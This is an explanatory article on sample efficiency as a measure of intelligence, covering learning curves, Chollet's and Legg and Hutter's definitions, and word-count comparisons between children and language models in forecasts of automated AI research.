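# Sample efficiency as a measure of intelligence and as a basis for forecasting automated AI research

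## What sample efficiency is and why it enters forecasts of AI research

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a given task. A child who can pick out a giraffe after seeing two pictures of one is more sample-efficient, on that task, than a program that needs a thousand. The term comes from statistics and machine learning, where it helps engineers decide how much data to collect. Some researchers now treat sample efficiency as the core of intelligence. The computer scientist François Chollet, for example, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Since 2025, forecasters have argued over whether AI systems that learn from far more data than people do can still take over AI research.

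### Samples, learning curves and the efficiency ratio

A sample is one unit of a learner's experience. For a program that learns to classify photographs, it is one labeled photograph. For a program that learns a video game, it is one step of play or one frame of the screen. For a language model, it is usually a token, the unit of text that the model reads, which is roughly three quarters of an English word. A count of samples means little without its unit, and even tokens vary in size, depending on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the language model Motif 3 was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. The same text comes to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers the developers tried, because theirs can pack several words into one token.

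A learning curve plots performance against the number of samples. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) gives the standard definition for a learning algorithm. The curve's value at n is the error the algorithm is expected to make on new examples after training on n examples from the same source, averaged over many possible training sets of that size. The curve's forerunner in psychology instead tested recall of material the learner had already seen. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus counted the repetitions a person needs to memorize a string of nonsense syllables.

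Let N_A(e) be the smallest number of samples at which learner A's average error falls to e. The efficiency ratio of learners A and B is then N_A(e)/N_B(e), so a ratio of 4 means that A needs four times as much data as B to reach the same error. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (2021) uses the same construction, comparing algorithms by the minimal number of samples each needs to reach a set error with a set probability. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines the efficiency of a single algorithm as 1/S, where S is the number of samples it needs to reach a given score. Dorner fixes the score and counts the samples, rather than the reverse, because needing twice the samples for the same score clearly means half the efficiency, while twice the score in a video game need not mean twice the skill.

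An invented example shows how much the ratio depends on the error one chooses. Suppose that after n examples learner A has an error of 0.10 + 1/√n, and learner B an error of 3/√n. After 100 examples A is ahead, with an error of 20% against B's 30%. After 10,000 examples A has reached 11% and B 3%. Solving each formula for n gives the data that each learner needs:

| Target error e | N_A(e) | N_B(e) | N_A(e)/N_B(e) |
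|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 100 | 225 | 0.44 |
| 15% | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| 12% | 2,500 | 625 | 4 |
| 11% | 10,000 | 744 | 13.4 |
| 10% | never | 900 | no finite value |

So we can correctly describe A as four times as efficient as B, a quarter as efficient, or incapable of the task. Real learners behave this way quite often. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees on 36 datasets. Logistic regression, in its basic form, separates two classes with a single straight boundary, while decision trees split the data with a series of yes-or-no questions. The curves crossed in 15 of the 36. Logistic regression did better on small samples and decision trees on large ones. One plausible explanation is that a strong built-in assumption helps when data is scarce but limits accuracy when there is more of it.

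The ratio depends just as much on when the counting starts. If learner B has already had the equivalent of 200 examples by then, it needs only 25 new ones to reach an error of 20%, while A still needs 100. The ratio rises from 0.44 to 4, although B learns exactly as before. A learner's prior is whatever it already knows or is built to assume. Every adult and every trained language model brings a prior to a new task, so anyone comparing them has to specify whose earlier experience counts.

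Some learning curves are also ill-behaved, meaning that at some point more data makes the error worse or the gains from more data fail to taper off smoothly. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, measured curves for 28 learners on 265 datasets and found that about 14% were significantly ill-behaved. Excluding a dummy program that always guesses the most common class, the share ranged from 1.5% for decision trees to 58% for one type of support vector machine, an older method of drawing boundaries between classes. It was 28% for a simple neural network. If a curve dips below the target error and climbs back above it, the definition of N_A(e) must specify whether to use the first point at which the learner reaches e or the point after which it stays there. The study used ordinary tabular data and did not test language models. Studies of large neural networks plot far fewer points per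 curve, so any such bumps would be hard to detect.

It is easy to forget that sample efficiency can only be compared between learners that reach the same performance. *Sensi* (2026), a paper on a game-playing agent built around a language model, claims a 50- to 94-fold improvement in sample efficiency. The agent finished its learning curriculum in about 32 actions, while a rival system reportedly takes 1,600 to 3,000 per game, but the agent had learned incorrect facts about the game. The paper defends the figure by arguing that speed of learning is what matters for the wider research programme. However, the comparison does not hold the two systems to the same level of performance, so dividing their action counts does not give an efficiency ratio.

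### What counts as a sample at each stage of training

A large language model learns in several stages, and each has its own natural unit for counting samples. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives unusually complete counts for the largest.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The model starts with no knowledge and repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The K2 team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then continued in the same way on about 1.9 trillion more, which were chosen more carefully and arranged in longer documents. The pretraining data include roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, which software generated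 for training. These count as samples when measuring how much text a model must read, but not when measuring how much information people must supply.

Post-training shapes particular skills. Part of it is fine-tuning on demonstrations, for which the K2 team used 330 billion tokens. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, a checking program or another model scores the result, and the training algorithm makes successful behaviour more likely. Each time the K2 team drew a task, it generated between 8 and 128 complete attempts, called rollouts, depending on the skill.

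Its training for tool use shows how much the possible sample counts differ. Each update of the weights used 128 rollouts on each of 16 tasks, and over 100 updates the average task score rose from 47.3% to 53.0%. In total, the training involved 1,600 draws of a task, about 205,000 rollouts, 4.74 million tool calls and, at the reported 10,700 to 18,300 tokens per rollout, between two and four billion tokens. A paper could report any of these four numbers as its sample count, and the choice could change a comparison with a person who practised on a few dozen exercises by a factor of more than a million.

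Some developers add a step after reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then trains a single model to match their outputs. The final model's samples include the outputs of other models, which themselves took a great deal of data to train.

In in-context learning, a model adapts to a small number of samples in its prompt or working memory without changing its weights. The samples might be three examples of an unfamiliar notation or the record of its last twenty moves in a game. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes in-context learning as already much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, though with some large weaknesses. However, in-context learning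 relies on the model's earlier training, so the sample count depends on whether that training is included. A model that picks up a notation from three examples has needed three samples if it is excluded and about seventeen trillion if it is included.

### Samples, computation and energy

Compute efficiency is how few arithmetic operations a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and energy efficiency is how little energy it needs. Both can improve while sample efficiency stays the same or gets worse.

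*K2-Horizon* compares two mid-sized models trained on the same data. The dense model uses all of its 32 billion parameters on every token, while the sparse model has 36 billion but activates fewer than 5 billion at a time. The sparse model scores within a few points of the dense one on every benchmark. Since the computation per token grows roughly with the number of active parameters, the sparse model reached nearly the same skill with perhaps a seventh of the computation, but it was trained on just as many tokens. The sparse design therefore greatly improved compute efficiency without improving sample efficiency.

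One program can also train on more samples than another in less time. In figures Dorner collected for programs that learn Atari video games, DQN (2015) trained on 200 million frames per game over nine and a half days, while MuZero (2019) trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours. MuZero got through a hundred times as many frames in about a twentieth of the time because its developers had far more and faster chips.

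Developers can also often reduce the number of samples a model needs by using more computation, for example by training a bigger network or making several passes over the same data. Energy use also depends on the hardware. The same training run, with the same data and number of operations, uses less electricity on more efficient chips. Comparing how many watts a brain and a data centre use is therefore different from comparing how many words each has to read.

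Which of the three matters most depends on what is scarce. Simulated experience is nearly free, and Dorner cites one system that generated a billion frames of a game for about $25. Real-world experience is slow to gather, and robots break. Wasting samples therefore matters little in a simulator but a great deal in a laboratory, or in any field where the data are the work of a few experts. Some of the data needed to learn research are also scarce. Code is abundant, but examples of good judgement about which experiment to run are not, and the newest techniques have no textbooks.

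### What "automated AI research" can mean

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, arranges the tasks of AI research on a ladder. From bottom to top, the levels are software and hardware engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. Forecasts of "automated AI research" refer to quite different levels of this ladder.

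The lowest milestone is an automated coder, a system that does the programming for AI research while people decide what to build and which experiments to run. On its own, it might not speed up research much. If programming took half of a project's time and the system cut that to zero, the project would go only twice as fast, because the other half of the work would remain. This limit is Amdahl's law. Toner and colleagues describe such a future, in which AI takes over some activities completely and the remaining activities limit the overall speed.

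AI–human parity is a more demanding milestone. Forethought defines it as the point when an AI company with its AI systems but no human researchers would make roughly as much research progress as the same company with its human researchers but no AI developed after 2020. People may still be contributing at that point, and Forethought guesses that people and AI together might achieve ten times as much as the people alone, because their strengths differ. Because the definition concerns total output, AI systems could reach parity through numbers, speed and breadth of knowledge while still learning less efficiently than any of the human researchers. Parity is also hard to observe, since no company will operate under either condition.

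At the last milestone, AI systems drive the entire research process without people. Toner and colleagues point out that this requires automating the upper rungs, and in January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Public targets are often vaguer than these definitions. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which could mean parity or full automation, and those could arrive years apart.

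### The dispute

Language models have become much more capable while their training data have grown to tens of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the training-data vendor Kili Technology, and the larger version of V4 on 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the writer Dwarkesh Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning in recent years. He credits more and better data for most of the progress, and puts the gap in sample efficiency between frontier models and people at close to a million-fold. One could conclude that such systems will stall at research, where the problems are new and the examples few, but Patel leaves that question open. Forethought accepts that AI will probably still be a weak learner when it reaches human parity, but expects this to slow progress without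 stopping it, partly because automated researchers can work on the weakness itself. Participants in the Georgetown workshop were similarly divided between expecting rapid progress and expecting an early plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle the matter, since each side can explain away the other's findings. Much of the disagreement is about whether enough data about AI research can make up for learning slowly from it.

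## Choosing a definition: intelligence as learning efficiency or as skill

A system that learns slowly can still become very good at a task if it gets enough data. Whether it then counts as intelligent depends on whether intelligence is defined by what a system can do or by how little data it needs to learn to do it. The same language model can be close to human level under one definition and far below it under the other, so two forecasters can agree about what a model does and still disagree about how intelligent it is.

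### How developers can buy skill

François Chollet made the best-known case for defining intelligence as learning efficiency in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". AI researchers usually judge a system by its skill at a fixed task, such as a board game or video game. Chollet argues that such skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as high as they like by giving the system enough training data or built-in knowledge.

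A programmer who has worked out noughts and crosses can build skill into a program by writing down the right reply to every position, and the program will never lose. Skill can also come from more data. A program that only stores past positions, and copies the move that worked in the most similar one, will improve as its store grows and will play well with enough examples. The intelligence belongs to the programmer, or to the players whose games were stored, and neither program can adapt if the rules change. Legg and Hutter (2007) make the same point about chess in *Universal Intelligence*. Under altered rules, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

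Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalise. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmarks based on his paper, uses this to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans".

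### Chollet's formula

The formula separates a learner from the programs it produces, and scores the learner. The learner receives practice situations and feedback from a task, and produces a "skill program" that performs the task. For a chess student, the learner would be the student's brain, and the skill program would be the way of playing the student ends up with.

It measures everything in bits of information, using Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, whereas a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. The difference K(x) − K(x|y) is therefore the amount of information y contains about x.

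Let S be the shortest program that performs a task at a chosen level of skill θ, and let C be a curriculum, meaning a particular sequence of practice situations. Chollet, who writes H where this section has K, defines three quantities, each as a fraction of K(S):

- Generalisation difficulty is GD = K(S|S_C)/K(S), where S_C is the shortest program that performs optimally on the practice situations. It is the share of the full solution that is missing from the simplest solution to the practice. If the simplest solution to the practice already solves the whole task, GD is zero.
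- Priors are P = [K(S) − K(S|L₀)]/K(S), where L₀ is the learner before practice begins. This is the share of the solution that the learner already has.
- Experience, E, is the total information about S that the practice data provide and the learner does not yet have. At each step t, one takes K(S|L_t) − K(S|L_t, D_t), where L_t is the learner at that step and D_t is the data it receives. One then adds up the steps and divides by K(S).

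The learner's intelligence over a scope of tasks is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ_C p(C) · GD/(P + E) ]

Here ω is the importance the tester gives to the task, and p(C) is the probability of curriculum C. The sum covers only the curricula after which the learner reaches the skill level θ. If the learner doesn't reach θ after any curriculum, the task adds nothing to its score.

Chollet's measure of experience, E, counts task-relevant information that is new to the learner, not samples. A million frames of a blank screen add nothing to E because they contain no information about how to play a game. A learner that retains little of each example has to receive the same information many times, and every repetition counts because the information is still new to that learner. E therefore tends to be high for slow learners, but the number of tokens in a training run does not determine it.

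Suppose that two programs, A and B, learn a card game and end up with the same solution, the shortest program that plays at the required level. It is 1,000 bits long. The simplest program that handles all the practice hands leaves 500 of those bits unexplained, so GD is 0.5. Both learners start with 500 bits of useful knowledge, for example that high cards usually beat low ones, so P is 0.5. A retains everything it is shown and needs only the missing 500 bits. B forgets most of what it sees and takes in 4,500 bits before it plays as well as A. A third program, C, does not learn at all, because its programmer wrote the whole solution into it. With ω and θ set to 1 and a single curriculum, the scores are:

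| System | Priors P | Experience E | Skill | GD/(P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | same | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 4.5 | same | 0.1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | same | 0.5 |

A and B would rank equally in a tournament, but the formula gives A five times B's score. B had nine times as much experience as A, but the gap in scores is smaller because both learners started with the same priors.

C's score is awkward for a measure that is supposed to discount skill that comes from built-in knowledge or extensive training. The formula produces this score because it treats a bit of built-in knowledge exactly like a bit the system learned. Lucky guesses aside, any system that reaches the shortest solution must have got all 1,000 bits from its priors or its experience, so P + E is at least 1 and no system can score above 0.5 on this task. C's weakness appears only when the average includes other games, for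 which its programmer prepared nothing. The choice of tasks therefore matters as much as the ratio, and the tasks have to be new to both the developers and the system. ARC Prize states both conditions in its explanation of the definition.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and condense them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn it into mathematics. An agent π takes an action at each turn, and its environment μ returns an observation and a reward. The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, where no environment may pay out more than 1 in total. The agent's universal intelligence is

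Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and that stays within the limit on reward. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, so a 10-bit environment counts about a million times as much as a 30-bit one. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation and tries a random action a tenth of the time. The crude agent can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

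Universal intelligence depends partly on how fast an agent learns. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that finds a reward of 0.9 per turn almost immediately, and another that explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second 36. The second catches up at turn 640. Which agent does better overall depends on when an environment gives its rewards, much as the efficiency ratio of two learners depends on the target error. Legg and Hutter remark that one could call an agent that learns very quickly "data efficient".

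Unlike Chollet's definition, Legg and Hutter's makes no adjustment for what an agent is given before the test. An engineer can therefore raise an agent's universal intelligence by building in knowledge of many simple environments. Legg and Hutter don't consider this a defect, because they care only whether the agent performs well, not how it came to do so.

The weights are more controversial. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligence test may ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's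 razor. Without it, there is no obvious reason why the simplest environments should dominate the total, and other weights could rank the agents differently. Even if one accepts Occam's razor, K depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change the ranking, though they expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents and simple languages.

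### Psychometric tests and definitions by performance

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo approaches the problem through psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. An ordinary IQ score compares a person with other people, which is of little use for machines whose abilities may differ by orders of magnitude and change every year. Hernández-Orallo keeps the test questions but calculates each one's difficulty from the complexity of its pattern.

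His C-Test, as Legg and Hutter describe it, asks for missing letters. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g, because two interleaved series run in opposite directions, and has a complexity of 12. To make the difficulty computable, the test uses Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Every question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the test less sensitive to the choice of programming language. When people took the test, the results were intuitively reasonable.

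The C-Test avoids the main practical difficulty of universal intelligence, but the subject only has to find patterns in a finished sequence. Legg and Hutter would prefer a test in which the subject has to act. They also warn that standard IQ tests rely on the assumption that the subject is not a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions, which is safe to assume of people but not of machines.

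Hernández-Orallo also co-authored a recent test that does require action. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 popular phone and computer games and rated each for its demands on seven abilities, including memory, planning and learning how an unfamiliar world works. They gave 106 people and seven models from 2025 two minutes of play per game, pausing the game every second to give the models time to respond. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, and on 30 to 40% of the games the models made almost no progress. Judging by the ratings, the models were weakest at memory, planning and learning a game's rules.

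This comparison equalises the time each player spends on the game, but not what they knew beforehand. The people were 39 years old on average, and the models had read far more text than any person could. The scores therefore reflect both prior knowledge and learning speed, which Chollet's formula would separate.

Most definitions of AGI in public use refer to performance. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts prominent definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, and applies each to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

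| Family | What counts as an achievement | Is the claim correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance superiority | Matching or beating people on a set of cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Economic substitution | Doing most economically valuable work | Unclear without evidence of AI replacing workers |
| Capability ontology | Reaching a given level on scales of depth and breadth | No |
| Psychometric parity | Matching a well-educated adult in every core mental ability | No |
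| Skill acquisition | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | No |

OpenAI's founding charter is the example of the economic family. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" belongs to the capability family and places frontier language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI". For psychometric parity, Aguilera Briones cites a proposal by 33 authors, who found that models had strong knowledge but serious deficits in storing long-term memories. The claim and the proposal compare the models with the same well-educated adult, but the models come out ahead only if one counts the tasks they do well rather than requiring them to match the adult in every area.

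These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and by the paper's own account Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. Newer models could change the verdicts. A system that was good enough at everything would pass under all five definitions. The definitions conflict only while a system is strong in some respects and weak in others, which is when people want a forecast.

### Quantities that nobody can compute

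No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for arbitrary strings. Chollet's measures of priors, experience and generalisation difficulty all depend on it, as do the weights in Legg and Hutter's measure. For a task such as driving, nobody knows the shortest adequate program or how much of it people are born with.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although in practice they can check for only some. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. A precise definition therefore remains useful as a standard for judging imperfect tests. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness try to build such a test for universal intelligence, using a sample of randomly generated programs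 as environments.

Chollet controlled the quantities he could not calculate. His benchmark, ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that people acquire early in life, such as counting and recognising objects. If all solvers have this knowledge and see the same few examples, the proportion of puzzles they solve can be used in place of the formula. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games and also counts the player's moves.

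The substitution works only if the priors are similar. A developer who trains a model on millions of generated practice puzzles gives it priors that the puzzle designers did not intend, and the score overstates how well the model learns. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model might learn poorly or might lack visual knowledge that every child has. ARC results are evidence about learning efficiency, but they are not measurements of P, E or GD.

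### Which tasks to include

Every measure discussed so far can give a different ranking if the tasks change. Chollet accepts this and argues that intelligence is always relative to a scope of tasks. He chooses tasks on which people can be compared with machines, because human-like intelligence is the kind researchers want to build and know how to recognise. Legg and Hutter try to avoid choosing by including every computable task. Ying and colleagues object that a universal distribution gives most of its weight to games that no person would design or enjoy, so they use only games that people make for one another.

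A human-centred scope has drawbacks. Aguilera Briones notes that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chen (2026) argues in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that a specifically human standard is too anthropocentric for a definition that should apply to any agent. Both are reasons not to treat a single ARC score as a measure of general intelligence. They are weaker objections to Chollet's definition, because a forecaster can specify a different scope. A forecaster interested in research would choose research tasks and would not need to settle whether people or machines are more intelligent in general.

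### Knowing more and learning faster

Chen argues more broadly that learning efficiency does not match what people mean by intelligence. He compares six definitions using criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific definition should stay reasonably close to the everyday concept while being simple, more exact and more fruitful. Children learn many things faster than adults, so according to Chen, defining intelligence as learning efficiency implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. He adds that machines can memorise hundreds of thousands of items quickly, which would make them far more intelligent than people under this definition.

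The memorisation example is not a counterexample to Chollet's formula. If a task consists of repeating the practice items, the simplest solution to the practice also solves the task, so the generalisation difficulty and the score are both zero. Chen also says that Chollet assumes unlimited data, but the formula counts data against the score.

The example of children has more force. Adults often master a new board game faster than a child because they already know similar games, and Chollet would count that advantage as priors. After adjusting for priors, a child may well be the more efficient learner. Psychologists make a related distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge. Fluid intelligence declines during adulthood. Chollet's definition is closer to fluid intelligence, so if the everyday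 word covers both kinds, his definition captures only part of its meaning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, comes to a similar view. One speaker doubts that intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of it.

Chen is also right that learning curves cross, but wrong to conclude from this that Chollet's definition assumes a constant rate of learning. The definition fixes a level of skill θ and considers only the experience needed to reach it. The result therefore depends on the level the tester chooses, as it does with the efficiency ratio.

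The more serious problem for forecasting is that a slow learner with vast knowledge may do more useful work than a fast learner with little. Suppose a project requires 100 methods. A fast learner knows 40 of them and needs one day to learn each of the others, so it spends 60 days learning. A slow learner needs ten days per method but already knows 95, so it spends 50 days. With these numbers, the slow learner spends less time learning only if it lacks fewer than six methods.

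Chollet could accept this example without changing his definition, since he argues that greater skill doesn't require greater intelligence. But which of the two will finish the project first depends not only on learning efficiency but also on how much each already knows and how often the work requires something new.

### Buying data efficiency with computation

Chollet rejects skill as a measure of intelligence because developers can increase it by using more data, but they can also increase data efficiency by using more computation. A system might generate thousands of candidate rules for a puzzle, test each against the puzzle's three examples, and keep one that fits. With twice the computation, it could search more rules and might solve more puzzles from the same examples, even though its method of generating rules had not improved. According to Aguilera Briones, the second edition of ARC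 was a response to systems that had beaten the first by using more computation.

Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, takes the trade to its limit. It considers every program that could have produced a sequence and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n). It then discards the programs that contradict the data and predicts the next item by combining the predictions of the rest according to their weights. Suppose the shortest program that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 has 20 bits, and the shortest program for the polynomial that continues it with 58 has 60. The first program gets 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times the weight of the second, so after only four numbers the method strongly favours 10 over 58.

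One can also calculate how little data the method needs. Suppose a process of complexity K produces a sequence of zeros and ones. At each step, the error is the difference between the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the next digit and the true probability. The expected sum of the squared errors is at most about 0.35 × K, plus a small constant, however long the sequence is. For a process of 1,000 bits, that is at most about 350. Each error of more than one half adds more than a quarter to the sum, so the method should make fewer than about 1,400 such errors, even over an endless sequence.

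No computer can carry out the method. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, some of them never stop running, and no general procedure can identify all of those. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, extends the same idea from prediction to action and is also impossible to build. Unlimited computation would give a machine near-perfect data efficiency without any insight unique to people. People are remarkable because they learn so much from little data with a brain of limited size and speed.

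An obvious reply is to count the computation a learner uses as well. Chollet leaves it out of his main formula but suggests that one could include computation, time, energy or even risk. Other researchers make limited resources part of the definition. Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen reports a survey of experts in which 56% agreed with Wang's definition, more than agreed with any of the other eight.

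Legg and Hutter disagree, arguing that if limits on computation are an unavoidable fact about the world, the definition need not mention them. They say that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that nobody would consider a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person merely because its brain was smaller.

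The rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, but the amount of computation a model uses still matters in practice. Two models might each learn a task from ten examples, one with a dollar's worth of computation and the other with a million dollars' worth. Any claim about sample efficiency should therefore state how much computation was used. Combining examples and computation into a single score would require an exchange rate between them, and the right rate would depend on how scarce each is.

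### What each definition tells a forecaster

A definition based on performance describes what a system can do now. It requires a list of tasks, a standard of success and a comparison group, and one can usually check the result directly. But success on familiar tasks may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Chollet's definition concerns how well a system handles tasks that neither its training nor its developers have prepared it for. It gives little information about how much useful work the system does. Universal intelligence falls between these definitions because it measures performance, but across so many environments that an agent has to learn in order to do well.

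Forethought defines AI–human parity in AI research by performance, regardless of how the AI systems learned their skills. A system that reached parity through enormous training and many parallel copies might still not be AGI by ARC Prize's definition. Evidence that models learn less efficiently than people can help forecast the date of parity only if we also know how much of AI research is unfamiliar to the models, and how much data and computation they would need to make up the difference.

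## Comparing how people and language models learn language

Language is the easiest skill for comparing how much data people and machines need, because researchers can count words for both. Recordings show roughly how much speech children hear, and some developers publish the size of their training corpora. Dividing the size of a corpus by the number of words a child hears gives the most quoted figure in the dispute, a gap of nearly a million-fold. But the gap changes greatly if one also counts what children see, or compares only the data each learner needs to reach the same level of grammar.

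### Counting the words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by the age of 18, which Patel rounds to 200 million. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio of model tokens to human words is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens, 500,000 at 100 trillion, and a million only at 200 trillion, so Patel's "close to a million fold" describes the top of his range. For DeepSeek-V4, which was trained on 33 trillion tokens, the ratio is 165,000.

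*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) calculates lower and upper bounds on how many words a person takes in by the age of 20. Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, estimates that the people around a child produce at most about a million words a month, which matches Patel's rate. That adds up to more than 200 million words by the age of 20, and a keen reader might reach 400 million. Children in homes with little conversation hear closer to 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by then if they don't read.

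Measured counts fall between these bounds. In 2017, Gilkerson and colleagues published day-long recordings of children aged 2 to 48 months, who heard a few million adult words a year. At that pace, a child would hear tens of millions of words by age 12, well below the 140 million that Patel's rate implies.

Patel's calculation also divides tokens by words. The table below converts tokens to words at three quarters of a word each and shows how much the ratio depends on the choice of person and corpus.

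| Person | 10 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, little conversation, no reading (30 million words) | 250,000 | 825,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Patel's adult (200 million) | 37,500 | 124,000 | 375,000 |
| Age 20, keen reader (400 million) | 19,000 | 62,000 | 188,000 |

There is a good case for using the top row. Frank points out that children who hear far less language than others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, so that kind of learning doesn't require most of the words that a talkative family adds. This reasoning makes a million-fold gap plausible, though not for the reason Patel gives.

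Some published ratios are much smaller. Fyshe (2025), in *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, writes that a training set of more than a trillion words is 1,000 times what a typical 13-year-old has experienced. The 13-year-old would then have heard about a billion words, or about 220 in every waking minute since birth, which is faster than most people talk.

All of these ratios compare how much the two learners received, whereas the efficiency ratio compares how much each needs to reach the same performance. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens has learned more law, chemistry and computer code than any adult, and part of its training data went towards those subjects rather than English. Adults can also do things that the model can't, and the token count alone doesn't show which difference matters more.

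### Counting what children see

Children hear words while they see, touch and move among the things the words describe, which Frank thinks may be one reason they need so few words to learn language. A child can connect the word "ball" with a ball, whereas a model trained mostly on text has to learn what a ball is from sentences that mention one. If sensory experience counts as data, counting only the words a child hears greatly understates how much data the child receives.

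Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much visual data a child receives in slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard. He assumed that two million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second, and that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years. The total is 2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this measure, a four-year-old has received almost 60 times as much data as a model trained on that corpus.

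LeCun's figure for the fibres is too high. In 2006, Koch and colleagues measured how guinea pig retinal cells respond to natural scenes, and estimated from this that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through roughly a million fibres. That is 10 bits a second for each fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so the second might add 20% more information rather than double it. The largest disclosed text corpora have grown to about 40 trillion tokens, but text is redundant too. If a character of English carries about one bit of information and a token has four characters, each token carries about 4 bits, although it takes 16 to store.

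The table extends both versions of the calculation to the age of 12.

| | LeCun's assumptions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Information from both eyes | 160 million bits a second | 12 million bits a second |
| Waking time to age 12 | 200 million seconds | 200 million seconds |
| Total visual input | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ bits | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits |
| Text corpus | 10 trillion tokens × 16 bits | 40 trillion tokens × 4 bits |
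| Total text | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits |
| Visual input ÷ text | 200 | 15 |

Even 15 is probably too high, because the corrected calculation removes nearly all the redundancy from the text but leaves most of it in the visual input. A child who stares at a classroom wall for an hour learns little from it after the first few seconds, yet the calculation includes the whole hour. The calculation also leaves out the images and video that many frontier models train on.

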